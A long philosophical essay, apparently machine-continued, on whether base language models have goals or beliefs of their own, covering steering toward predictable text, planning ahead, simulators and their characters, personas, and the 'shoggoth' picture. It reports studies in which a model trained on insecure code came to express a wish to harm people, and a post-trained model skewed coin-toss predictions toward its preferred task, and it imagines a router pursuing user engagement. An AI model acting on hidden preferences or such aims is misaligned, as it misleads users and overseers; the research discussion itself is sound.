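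H is the expected surprise, in bits, of everything that follows, and α sets the strength of the steering. At α = 0 the model is faithful. If α = 0.1 and H is 30 for A and 5 for B, the probability of B rises from 40% to 78%, a change an observer could detect in a hundred samples.

A wish for predictable text, unlike a wish to predict faithfully, would be worth ascribing to base models if they steered their output toward such text. It would be a goal of the whole model, and ascribing it would let us predict choices that the design stance gets wrong.

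### Why pretraining does not reward steering

Because a model's outputs in pretraining don't change the text it reads, it has no direct incentive to control that text, as *Simulators* points out. The two-option example shows what this does to the loss. Suppose that real texts take option A 60% of the time, and let q be the probability that the model gives to A. Its expected loss over the choice and the ten tokens after it is:

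−0.6 · log₂ q − 0.4 · log₂(1 − q) + 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5

The last two terms come to 20 bits and don't contain q. The hard continuation follows in 60% of the texts whatever the model predicts, so changing q can't reduce this part of the loss. The model can reduce only the first two terms, whose sum is smallest when q is 0.6. A faithful model's total loss is about 21 bits. A model that gave B a probability of 99% would have a total loss of about 24 bits, so training would push q back towards 0.6.

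If a base model predicted human text faithfully and steered only the text it generated itself, training on human text could not correct it. Training wouldn't reward this habit either, so the habit would have to arise by accident or as a side effect of something useful. To rule it out, researchers have to examine text that base models generate.

### How predictable base models' own text is

If base models steered strongly, their text should become more predictable as it went on. Cao and colleagues had base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' uncertainty per token kept rising on their own text, whereas their average surprise per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had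 already reported this rise in GPT-2.

Cao and colleagues attribute the drift to accumulating errors. Sampling occasionally produces a strange token, the model then has to continue a text unlike those it trained on, and its next choices are worse. Larger models drift almost as much in prose, though somewhat less in code. These errors could hide weak steering toward predictable text, but a strong preference for it would surely have shown up. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, instead lowers the uncertainty, and lowers it too much in the largest models.

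In an earlier experiment on a different kind of steering, Murphy and Kinniment told models to choose at random between two options labelled A and B, one an abusive rant and the other a friendly greeting. Over 1,088 prompts, the base GPT-3 models gave the two letters almost equal probability on average, while three of four post-trained InstructGPT models favoured the greeting's letter. Murphy and Kinniment later realised that this preference need not show foresight. Although the letters themselves are harmless, a model could learn to avoid any letter printed beside abuse without anticipating what it would have to write next. In the discussion of their post, *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, a commenter added that a purely predictive model would also avoid the rant if its prompt described an AI that never says anything offensive.

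Their experiment concerned abuse, and there is no reason to expect abuse to be hard for a base model to predict. Murphy and Kinniment suggest a more direct test. Suppose "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text, and once it is followed by a strange symbol and then a long string of a's. A faithful model should write the symbol after "this" about once in 10,000 times. A model that steers toward predictable text should write it much more often, because the string of a's is so easy to predict. Such cases are hard to find in an enormous training set.

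### Repetition loops

Base models sometimes repeat a phrase over and over, especially when a program always picks the most likely token. Each token in such a loop is almost fully predictable, so a system that wanted predictable text would end up in one. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes repetition as a self-reinforcing state of low uncertainty that is hard to leave.

A model can be hard to dislodge from a repetitive loop without having a goal, just as a ball can be hard to dislodge from a hole. Researchers trace many loops to parts of the network called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely. Each repetition gives them another example to copy. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that certain neurons amplify this copying. In Bennett's terms, one mechanical rule covers the behaviour,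 so explaining it doesn't require a goal.

The two-option example shows the difference between falling into a loop and seeking one. Suppose option B starts a loop. A program that always takes the most likely token will choose A, which has probability 0.6 against B's 0.4, and miss the loop, even though choosing B would lead to 24 fewer bits of total surprisal. A system that wanted predictable text would choose B despite its lower probability. So a loop is evidence of steering only if the model enters loops more often than its predictions of human text would justify.

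Models also differ in ways that a shared goal wouldn't explain. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started 17 pretrained models from 96 random pairs of tokens. Each model saw only the last two tokens, and its most likely next token was always chosen. Among base models trained on the same collection of text, those in the Pythia family ended up repeating one token forever in 37% to 80% of runs, compared with at most 5% for those in the GPT-Neo family. Models in both families often reached a line break, after which the Pythia models predicted another line break and the GPT-Neo models predicted something else. All of them had been trained to lower the same loss, so the difference seems to lie in what each model learned about line breaks. The result may not apply to ordinary prompts, because nine extra tokens of context can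 change it.

### Preparing for later tokens

Pretraining rewards computation that helps a model predict later tokens as well as the next one. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, can reuse at later positions what it computed at earlier ones. The loss on the hundredth token therefore depends partly on computations at the tenth, and training adjusts the weights used at both positions to reduce it. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use "pre-caching" for cases where a model computes something useless for the present token because it will be useful later. They contrast this with "breadcrumbs", where whatever helps with the present token also happens to help later.

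"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tested for pre-caching, in which a model computes information that doesn't help with the current token but will help with later ones. It compared normally trained base models with ones trained while blocking the influence of later losses on earlier computations. On an artificial task that required preparation, the blocked model did little better than one that always output zero. On ordinary text, the difference was small. A GPT-2-sized model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with the block, while a model that could use nothing from earlier positions did much worse, at 5.33. So most of the useful information from earlier positions was what the paper calls breadcrumbs, information computed for the current prediction that also helps with later ones. In Pythia base models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered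 more as size increased.

Preparing for later tokens can make a model worse at predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues trained a model to focus its computation on the next token, taking its information about earlier text from a normal model. Its loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the normal model. *LightMTP* (2026) reports a larger trade-off in models also trained to anticipate several tokens, where more anticipation eventually made next-token predictions worse.

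Murphy and Kinniment use a common definition of non-myopia, under which a model is non-myopic if it can accept a higher loss on the next token in return for a lower loss over many tokens. Pretraining rewards pre-caching, in which a model spends some of its limited computation on predicting later text. A model that does this fits the definition, even though it gains nothing by changing what the later text will be.

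A model can also contain useful information about later tokens without any trade-off. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If training builds a feature because it helps at one position, the model may also compute it at others where it isn't yet needed. So finding information about later tokens inside a model doesn't show that training put it there to help predict them.

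### Planning a word ahead, and planning a rhyme

Writers of English sometimes have to choose a later word first, as when they write "an" because the next word will be "accountant." In the discussion of Murphy and Kinniment's post, a commenter reported that base GPT-3 gave "a" a higher probability than "an" when the prompt pointed to a tiger, and gave the two almost equal probability when it pointed to an orangutan. Another participant replied that anticipating the animal doesn't sacrifice next-token accuracy, because it helps the model predict the article.

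Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the mechanism of planning in the Qwen-3 family. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activated internal features for "accountant", and switching such features off made it worse at choosing "an". They traced this mechanism only in post-trained models, but they also gave the base versions the same task, and all but the smallest chose "an" correctly more often than their post-trained counterparts. Looking one word ahead evidently doesn't require post-training.

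Rhyming requires looking further ahead than the next token. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, a line ending in "grab it". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), the model's next line ended with "starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the model's features for "rabbit", it ended with "powerful habit". Those features were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting features for a different word at that point made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

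Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. In the larger of their post-trained Qwen models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words in between didn't make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words had. The models mostly carried the rhyme forward and used it near the end of the second line.

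The newest test, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), used four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The models rhymed only after being given some rhyming lines. Jacopin tried to insert a new rhyme word at the line break. In 703 of 720 samples, the model wrote that word as the first word of the next line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. He then replaced all of the model's computations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

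Jacopin doesn't take this as a refutation of the Claude result, and he is right not to, since his models are tiny by current standards and planning seems to increase with size. These experiments don't show whether Claude planned its rhymes because it was larger or because it had been post-trained. Hanna and Ameisen mention one reason to suspect that post-training matters. In pretraining, a model that fails to prepare for a word still gets the correct preceding words, because they are already in the text. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from whatever it wrote, so poor planning hurts its performance more.

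### Whether looking ahead is having a goal

Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming doesn't require a goal. A planned rhyme is a better candidate for one. Suppose a large base model represented "rabbit" at the line break, and an experimenter then inserted an unexpected word halfway through the line. If the model reworded the rest of the line to end on "rabbit", and did so after many different interruptions, the goal of ending on that word would predict its choices better than a list of familiar phrases would. By Bennett's standard it would be a real goal, though a very small one that lasted for a single line. As with David's plans, we could ask whether the goal belonged to the model or to the poet whose verse it was writing.

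A goal of reaching a rhyme still wouldn't be a wish to predict. Human poets plan their rhymes, so a faithful predictor of poetry has to give a high probability to words that lead up to one. If a model were steering toward text that is easier to predict, its choice of rhymes would show it. Suppose poets would end a line with "habit" 60% of the time and "rabbit" 40%, and lines about rabbits were much easier to predict. A faithful model would keep to those proportions, while a steering model would write mostly about rabbits. The rhyme experiments didn't compare the model's rhyme frequencies with those of human poets.

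A comment on *Testing for Consequence Blindness in LLMs* suggests distinguishing a model's own behaviour from that of someone it is simulating by looking for a result that a surprisingly wide range of prompts lead to. A preference for predictable text, if it exists, should pass this test because it would affect recipes and forum quarrels as much as verse, whereas a planned rhyme appears only in poems.

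## Whether the goals belong to the model or to the characters it writes

In a story written by a base model, David wants a job at Nexus Corp, and this ambition predicts the lukewarm reference he gives Linda. But David is fictional, and the model has no use for the job. Under Dennett's criterion, a system has whatever goals best predict its behaviour, so an observer first has to decide which system is behaving. It could be the model, one run of the model, David, or the unnamed author whose story the model seems to be continuing.

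### Inferring who is writing

What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a program can predict their writing better by inferring their beliefs and desires. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. Its A-type authors believe one list of propositions, its B-type authors believe another, and its O-type authors believe everything on both lists, even where the lists contradict each other. Each article consists of ten propositions from a single author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without labelling the authors.

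The network learned to distinguish the three types of author. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author, close to the equal thirds in the training data. A simple classifier could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. If the lists are equally long and share no propositions, even a perfect classifier would be right only 98% of the time, because an O-type author will draw five propositions in a row from the same list one time in 16 and then cannot be distinguished from an A-type or B-type author.

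Andreas then set the network's internal state to its average for A-type articles, and the network wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time. So the network's information about who was writing affected what it wrote next.

Andreas claims that real language models sometimes infer a rough, partial version of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of the people it mentions, and that these inferences then shape what the model writes much as a person's own mental states shape what the person says. In one of his examples, other researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In another example, researchers asked language models questions that people on the internet often get wrong. With an ordinary prompt,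 about 38% of the answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

Andreas ascribes beliefs and desires to the individual people a model imitates, and he denies that the model as a whole is an agent. The encyclopedia network contradicts itself from one article to the next, so no single set of beliefs fits it. Andreas roughly defines a belief as a part of a system's internal state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, and a desire as a part that carries little information about that but a lot about what the agent will do. If a base model tracks David's ambition, that part of its state could meet the definition of a desire, but he would still attribute the desire to David.

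### A simulator and its characters

Janus's essay *Simulators*, published by Conjecture, supplies the usual vocabulary for this distinction. The model is a simulator, and the people and things in its text are simulacra. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen in an exam, but nobody concludes from a failing grade that the laws are bad at the subject, since another student can pass under the same laws. Similarly, an answer in a completion is evidence about the character who gave it, and a different prompt might produce a character who knows better.

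Janus ascribes goals to simulacra but denies that the network shares them, because it would just as readily write a character with the opposite goals, or make a character's plans fail for the sake of the story. Janus argues more generally that a model trained to predict can simulate agents of any competence up to the limit of its own ability, and with any goals, so it could write a self-sacrificing David as easily as an ambitious one.

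Some people who have used base models extensively describe them as agents that care only about playing roles. Janus thinks there is no evidence of such an agent behind the roles. It would presumably want to get better at playing them and to avoid being switched off, and nothing in pretraining rewards either desire.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) conclude that a base model set up as a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". They hold that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions", and that a simulacrum can only appear to have them, to the extent that it convincingly plays a character who does.

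"Role Play with Large Language Models" compares the chatbot to an improviser who works out the part while performing, and illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked anything. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers.

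David's character may be unsettled in the same way until the text settles it. The probability of an ending is then an average over the characters who fit the text so far:

p(ending) = Σ p(character | text so far) · p(ending | character)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70% of the Davids who fit the opening are ruthless and 30% are loyal. A ruthless David writes a lukewarm reference 90% of the time and a loyal one 10% of the time, so the probability of a lukewarm reference is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The model then happens to add a sentence in which David checks that nobody will find out, which is five times as likely with a ruthless David. The ruthless share rises to (0.7 × 5)/(0.7 × 5 + 0.3) = 0.92, and the probability of a lukewarm reference rises to 0.84. A random draw has made David more ruthless than he was a sentence earlier, which is not how people usually become ruthless.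 But an observer who rereads the text after each sentence can still use David's ruthlessness to predict what he does.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extend this picture to assistants such as Claude. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many different characters, and post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. A user who talks to Claude is mostly talking to that character. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to discuss the goals of Linda, David and the Assistant, but say that attributing goals to the language model itself "may be fraught".

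The persona selection model also predicts that further training on a response will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This fits the prediction, since a programmer who secretly sabotages a client's software is probably malicious in other ways too. When the researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect. One would not expect this difference from the code alone, but it makes sense if training changes the character, because supplying what a client asks for isn't malicious.

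This is good evidence that we can predict what language models do by thinking about characters. The models had been through post-training, but the explanation depends on what they learned about people before it.

### From David's ambition to the model's

One could argue that the model must share David's ambition. The ambition predicts the text, and only the model produces the text, so the ambition is the model's if the goals that best predict a system's behaviour are its own.

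The same reasoning would wrongly attribute a character's goals to a novelist. Someone writing about a poisoner works out each step by thinking about what the poisoner wants, and so does the reader, but nobody infers that the novelist wants to poison anyone. The novelist has other goals, such as finishing the book and surprising its readers. We can use those goals to predict events that we couldn't predict from the poisoner's, such as the poisoner's arrest in the last chapter.

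An actor's own goals can show in a performance. Marks and colleagues imagine an actor who has Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. An audience that had been predicting Hamlet's behavior from his grief and suspicion of his uncle would be baffled, and would correctly conclude that someone else's goals were affecting his lines.

If a computer simulated the physics of a town in enough detail, the people in it might want jobs and resent their rivals, even though the equations that moved their atoms would have no goals of their own.

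In each case, it would be a mistake to attribute the character's goal to whatever produces the character. The simulation seems closest to a base model, because there is little sign that base models steer their text toward goals of their own. But the likeness is imperfect, as *Simulators* acknowledges. A base model's weights contain a great deal of information about offices and references, and the laws of physics contain none. When a prompt states that David wants the job, the model has to supply what ambitious people do to get it.

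Someone who thinks the goals belong to the model can draw a better comparison with the human brain, which also produces a person's behaviour, yet nobody says that it merely simulates someone with ambitions. If Andreas is right, a model's record of David's desire affects David's words much as a real desire affects a real person's words, and it isn't obvious what else the model would need for the desire to be its own. Who owns the ambition can also seem not to matter once the text has effects. If a program sent David's reference to a real employer, a real Linda would lose the job either way. Shanahan and colleagues concede that when role play can affect the world through tools such as email, the distinction between acting for oneself and playing a character who does so begins to look "a little moot".

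This is a serious argument, but it implies that the model has conflicting goals. A brain normally produces one person, whose goals explain most of what the body does. The model writes both Linda, who wants the job, and David, who wants her not to get it, so by this argument it would have both wishes at once.

The model writes the events around David as well as his actions. David can affect his chances only by what he does, such as writing a faint recommendation, but the model could write that the head of Nexus Corp had always preferred him. If the model wanted David to succeed, we should expect him to be lucky as well as cunning. His trains would run on time, and rival candidates would fall ill. He might well be lucky in a novel, because novelists make their heroes lucky and a good predictor of novels would do the same. But if he were also lucky when the prompt was the opening of a dry newspaper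 report, that would suggest that something other than David was working towards his success. If he weren't, his ambition would predict only his own actions, and calling it the model's would be misleading.

### Which part of the system could be a believer

The question of which of a language model's outputs belong to the same mind is what philosophers call the individuation problem. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) survey the answers and point out that the problem arises even for someone who ascribes mental states only as a useful fiction, since they still have to decide which outputs to explain by the same beliefs.

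Chalmers rejects the view that the goals belong to the model itself. Beckmann and Butlin report that he gives three reasons. A model is an abstract function that needn't be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. Goldstein and Lederman also hold that ascribing beliefs and desires to a whole model doesn't predict its behaviour adequately. Because they are interpretationists, they conclude from this that the model as a whole has no beliefs or desires.

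Under Dennett's criterion, the inconsistency matters most. It is also a bigger problem for base models than for the assistants that these philosophers mainly discuss. Goldstein and Lederman can at least start by describing an assistant as tending to be helpful, honest and harmless, and then add whatever goals the prompt gives it, but for a base model they could list only the prompt's goals.

A smaller candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever computers run it. Chalmers prefers a thread, which can continue even if the company switches to a different model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin think a switch ends one mind and begins another, because the new model has to read the transcript and build its own internal states. If the old model was planning to end a line of verse on "rabbit", the new one might choose "habit".

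For a base model, a virtual instance is roughly one run on one text. David's ambition and the recipe in the next prompt therefore belong to different instances and don't conflict. But Linda and David are still in the same run, and a mind that wanted what both of them want would be no easier to predict than the whole model. So in a story, a single believer would have to be something smaller than an instance.

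Beckmann and Butlin propose two such divisions, both based on personas. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise when it returns and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. On their instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which one persona is active. On their model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that operate whenever a given persona is active, in any conversation with the same model.

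The model-persona and instance-persona views differ on a case that Chalmers bases on letters to him from people who believe they have found a conscious being inside a chatbot. A user grows attached to a being Chalmers calls Aura, loses the account, and later coaxes the same model into talking like Aura again. Aura has come back on the model-persona view, whereas on the instance-persona view this is a new individual with the same character.

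Both views have problems. Two conversations with Aura share no memories and may contain contradictory beliefs, which counts against saying they involve one mind. But if an assistant gradually turns into Aura during a conversation, Aura has access to everything the assistant learned, so it is strange to say a new mind has begun. Similarly, people usually say that Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head, was the same man afterwards. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the views and argue only that both deserve to be considered alongside the virtual instance.

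Their own small experiment suggests that a persona is more than a pattern an observer reads into the words. They gave Qwen 3 32B, a post-trained model, a conversation in which it had come to speak as Aura. They then shifted the internal states the model had stored for its own earlier turns toward those of an ordinary assistant, without changing the transcript. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times it was asked who it was, while the altered model always called itself a language model.

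David probably does not qualify as a persona. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower, and say that a model can play Charles Darwin without there being a Darwin persona. Their three likely personas are the helpful assistant, Aura, and the malicious character that appears after training on insecure code, and the evidence for them comes mainly from post-trained models. They also concede that if there are no natural boundaries between characters, the simulator view "seems more apt". Base models may well lack such boundaries, since no one has trained them to settle on a particular character.

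### The assistant's direction in base models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report one finding that directly concerns base models. They looked for the Assistant character inside three post-trained models. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. One can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and measure which direction the points move when the model changes character.

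Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, including a bard, a ghost and a consultant. It answered 240 questions in each role under five differently worded instructions, which made 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the activations for the answers in which the model took on the role, and then found the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's ordinary assistant character was almost at the end of the range, only 3% from the edge. Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis as a difference between two averages:

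v = average activations as the assistant − average activations in the other roles

To find out whether post-training had created this structure, they repeated the analysis on the base version of one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, recording its activations as it read answers that the post-trained version had written. The main direction was nearly the same, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.93 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The next two directions had similarities of 0.87 and 0.83.

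Some of this agreement probably comes from the text, since both models processed the same answers and a bard's answers don't read like a consultant's. The result shows that the base model already distinguished these speakers in almost the same way, but not that it would have produced them unprompted.

In a second test, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added multiples of it to the base models' activations while those models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions for each opening at each strength, and another model sorted them into categories. When the base models were steered further toward the assistant end, both wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often about a religious purpose. The speakers also described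 themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters that the base model could already write, and that associations such as being an AI are added later.

So developers don't have to create a helpful character from nothing. But a model can have a direction for helpfulness without wanting to be helpful, just as a novelist can know how kind people talk without being kind. The researchers had to push the base models along that direction to get more therapists. The result also doesn't establish the separate regions that Beckmann and Butlin's model-persona view needs. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles in the post-trained models, so the space of characters is fairly simple, but it could still be smooth, with no boundaries between regions.

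### Characters in a fiction

A fictionalist denies that anyone has David's ambition, so there is no need to find an owner for it. It is true in the story that David wants the job, just as it is true in Conan Doyle's stories that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. We can reason about David's motives, and even bet on them, because the model keeps the story consistent, but it doesn't follow that David has a mental state.

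Holmes's words are already in print, so he can't respond to anything new, but an observer can change David's circumstances and see what he does. If David's behavior changes as an ambitious man's would, it shows the kind of pattern that Dennett counted as a real desire. This doesn't refute the fictionalist, because Conan Doyle could also have said what Holmes would do in a new case, and we don't think Conan Doyle had a second mind called Holmes.

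Holmes's case differs from David's because Holmes has an author with goals of his own. We can best predict what Conan Doyle does at his desk by describing him as a man writing a story, and Holmes's aims enter that description only as part of the story. For the same reason, the wishes of the bored Martian operator mattered more than those of the body he controlled. If a base model has no aims of its own, there is no writer to take David's place in the description. Someone who accepts Dennett's criterion then has some reason to say that David, or the stretch of processing that produces him, has a small and short-lived goal. A fictionalist will say that nobody has that goal and that the criterion is wrong.

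The question matters more the longer a character lasts. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats a chatbot's professed desires as role play, but suggests that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory might narrow the gap between playing a part and having real needs and desires. David exists for only a paragraph, and nothing he wants carries over to the next prompt, so it seems natural to call him a fiction. It would be much harder to call a character a fiction if it had pursued one project for a year, remembered its setbacks, and written to real people about them.

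### Shoggoths and operating systems

People also have a separate dispute about whether anything beyond the characters has aims, and they often use pictures to argue it. In a popular cartoon, the language model is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and the assistant is the small smiling mask it wears. On this view, the model has purposes of its own, perhaps very strange ones, and plays characters only because doing so serves those purposes. Knowing everything about the character wouldn't be enough to predict the system, because the model could stop playing that character.

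The opposing view likens the model to an operating system that runs the characters neutrally, and only the characters have goals. Marks and colleagues say people usually think of base models this way. They set aside the "especially extreme" view that a base model is already an agent that makes predictions for its own ends, so most of their discussion is about what post-training might add.

One intermediate position is that post-training might produce a simple mechanism, called a router, that chooses among characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it.

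A story can also have a direction that no character intends. In a novel about a helpful AI that slowly becomes corrupt, the AI doesn't plan its own corruption. Marks and colleagues ascribe that direction to an implied author, or to the narrative itself. In a story written by a base model, David may betray Linda partly because the implied author wants a story about betrayal. This author isn't a shoggoth, because the model infers it from the prompt, as it infers David, and would infer an author with other aims from a different opening.

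Strange mistakes usually aren't evidence for a shoggoth, a model with goals of its own behind the characters it writes. Marks and colleagues imagine a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. The mistake would reveal an aim beyond portraying the character only if the writer had included it for some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message.

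Their most useful experiment tests whether the assistant's preferences affect how the model predicts a coin toss. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin to assign one of two tasks. The assistant likes one task, such as working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and strongly dislikes the other, such as writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. In that example, it wrote "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference persisted across 50 versions, which combined five liked tasks with five disliked ones and swapped the sides of the coin.

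The coin flip favoured the assistant even though the assistant wasn't speaking. One explanation, which fits the shoggoth view, is that the model itself has acquired the assistant's preferences. Another, which fits the operating-system view, is that the assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. A third is that the model has learned to expect stories in which things go the assistant's way. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence decides between these explanations. They also report that outside a chat, post-trained models mostly behave like base models. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file.

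The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such preference in the coin experiment, typically giving each outcome a probability of about 50%. This is some of the most direct evidence that a base model doesn't arrange events to suit itself, but the researchers tested only tasks that the post-trained assistant likes or dislikes. A base model with quite different preferences would have no reason to care which of these tasks came up, so it would also give 50%. To look for other preferences, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many other pairs of outcomes and check that any bias persisted whether the prompt was a novel, a news report or a forum post.

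Pretraining gives some reason to expect the coins to stay fair, because it penalises a model for predicting heads more or less often than real texts report it. A hidden preference could survive only if it was too weak or too rare to affect the loss much, or if it appeared only in text unlike anything in the training data.

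## Whether a base model can have beliefs without goals

*Making the “stance” explicit* reports gaining a lot from treating base models as having beliefs, but little from treating them as having goals. If a system has whatever beliefs and goals best predict its behaviour, this suggests that a base model has beliefs without goals.

A plausible reason for the difference is that base models learn from millions of authors who want different things but live in the same world. A travel guide, a biography and an exam answer have different purposes, yet all three should put the novelist Honoré de Balzac's wedding in the same town. An observer can therefore use the wedding's location to predict the model's output on many prompts, whereas David's ambition helps predict only how David's story continues.

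An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a fact can become worth ascribing. Specifying one town out of about 32,000 takes 15 bits. Suppose an observer who didn't know the town would have to guess among eight equally plausible places, which takes 3 bits per prompt. If the model names the right town 90% of the time and the observer expects this, the figure falls to 0.75 bits. Ascribing the belief therefore saves 2.25 bits per prompt, and by the seventh prompt the total saving exceeds the 15 bits needed to specify the town.

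Dennett's rules also make beliefs easier to ascribe to a base model than desires. Under these rules, we ascribe beliefs to a system based on the truths available to it, and desires based on its needs. The training text supplies truths, but a base model has no needs.

### The Balzac questions

Frankish tested the idea by asking ChatGPT 3.5 about Balzac's wedding. The chatbot replied that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where Sally, whose favourite author is Balzac, should go to see the town where he married. The answers were all consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv.

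Frankish argues that an observer could predict these answers only by ascribing to the chatbot the belief that Balzac was married there. From the design stance, the observer could expect a suitable answer but couldn't say which. The observer also had to credit the chatbot with some knowledge of weddings, such as that the bride and groom both attend. Frankish thinks millions of other beliefs would be just as useful, but he finds only one desire worth ascribing. He concludes that such systems are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", with plenty of beliefs and almost no desires.

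OpenAI had post-trained ChatGPT 3.5, and in another trial it said the wedding was in Paris. To repeat the test on a base model, a researcher could write documents that stop just before the location matters, such as a quiz sheet, a chapter of a biography, and a letter from Sally to a travel agent. A table of three-word frequencies might complete the quiz but could not complete Sally's letter. If a base model named Berdychiv in all three, the belief that the wedding was there would describe its completions better than a list of familiar phrases would.

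The example comes from Dennett, who took it from Chekhov's play *Three Sisters*, in which a character reads the sentence aloud from a newspaper. Dennett said he would bet that the sentence was true in a quiz show, though without much conviction. He called this kind of attitude to a sentence an opinion, to distinguish it from an ordinary belief. Frankish sees a similarity with chatbots, whose beliefs guide only what they write and may involve little understanding.

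Perhaps the chatbot's belief is just that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" makes a good answer. Frankish suspects that this description would predict the same replies. But the sentence never appears in Sally's letter, so the observer would have to attribute further beliefs to the chatbot about which sentences suit travel agents, biographers and everyone else. A belief about Balzac covers all of these cases in fewer words.

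### Names that models invent

Lederman and Mahowald consider the view that language models only transmit meanings that people have already given to words, as a library or photocopier does. They defend this view for most of what models write, including new sentences, but argue that names a model makes up are a problem for it.

In one test, GPT-4 had to choose a historical person, invent a name for that person, and state true facts using the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", evidently Robespierre, who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the model couldn't have copied the connection from its training text. In a second proposed task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes parts that didn't exist until it drew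 them.

Lederman and Mahowald explain the Starlight text by saying that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Starlight. They assume that models can perform such tasks reliably, and conjecture that models without training on human feedback can perform them well enough for the argument to apply.

The intentional-stance argument doesn't support ascribing beliefs without goals to a base model, because it ascribes beliefs, desires and intentions together. An observer who knew only that the model believes Robespierre was executed couldn't predict what it would write about Marion Starlight. The observer would also need to know the purpose of the name.

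In a base model's completion, that intention could belong to the imagined author of a guessing game, or it might be missing at first. According to an early clue, Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet defending the third estate, which fits the abbé Sieyès better than Robespierre, although Sieyès survived the Revolution. The clue may be a mistake, or the model may have written it before anything settled who Starlight was. A researcher could rerun the model many times from just after that clue and count how often Starlight turned out to be Sieyès.

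### Why a belief predicts nothing by itself

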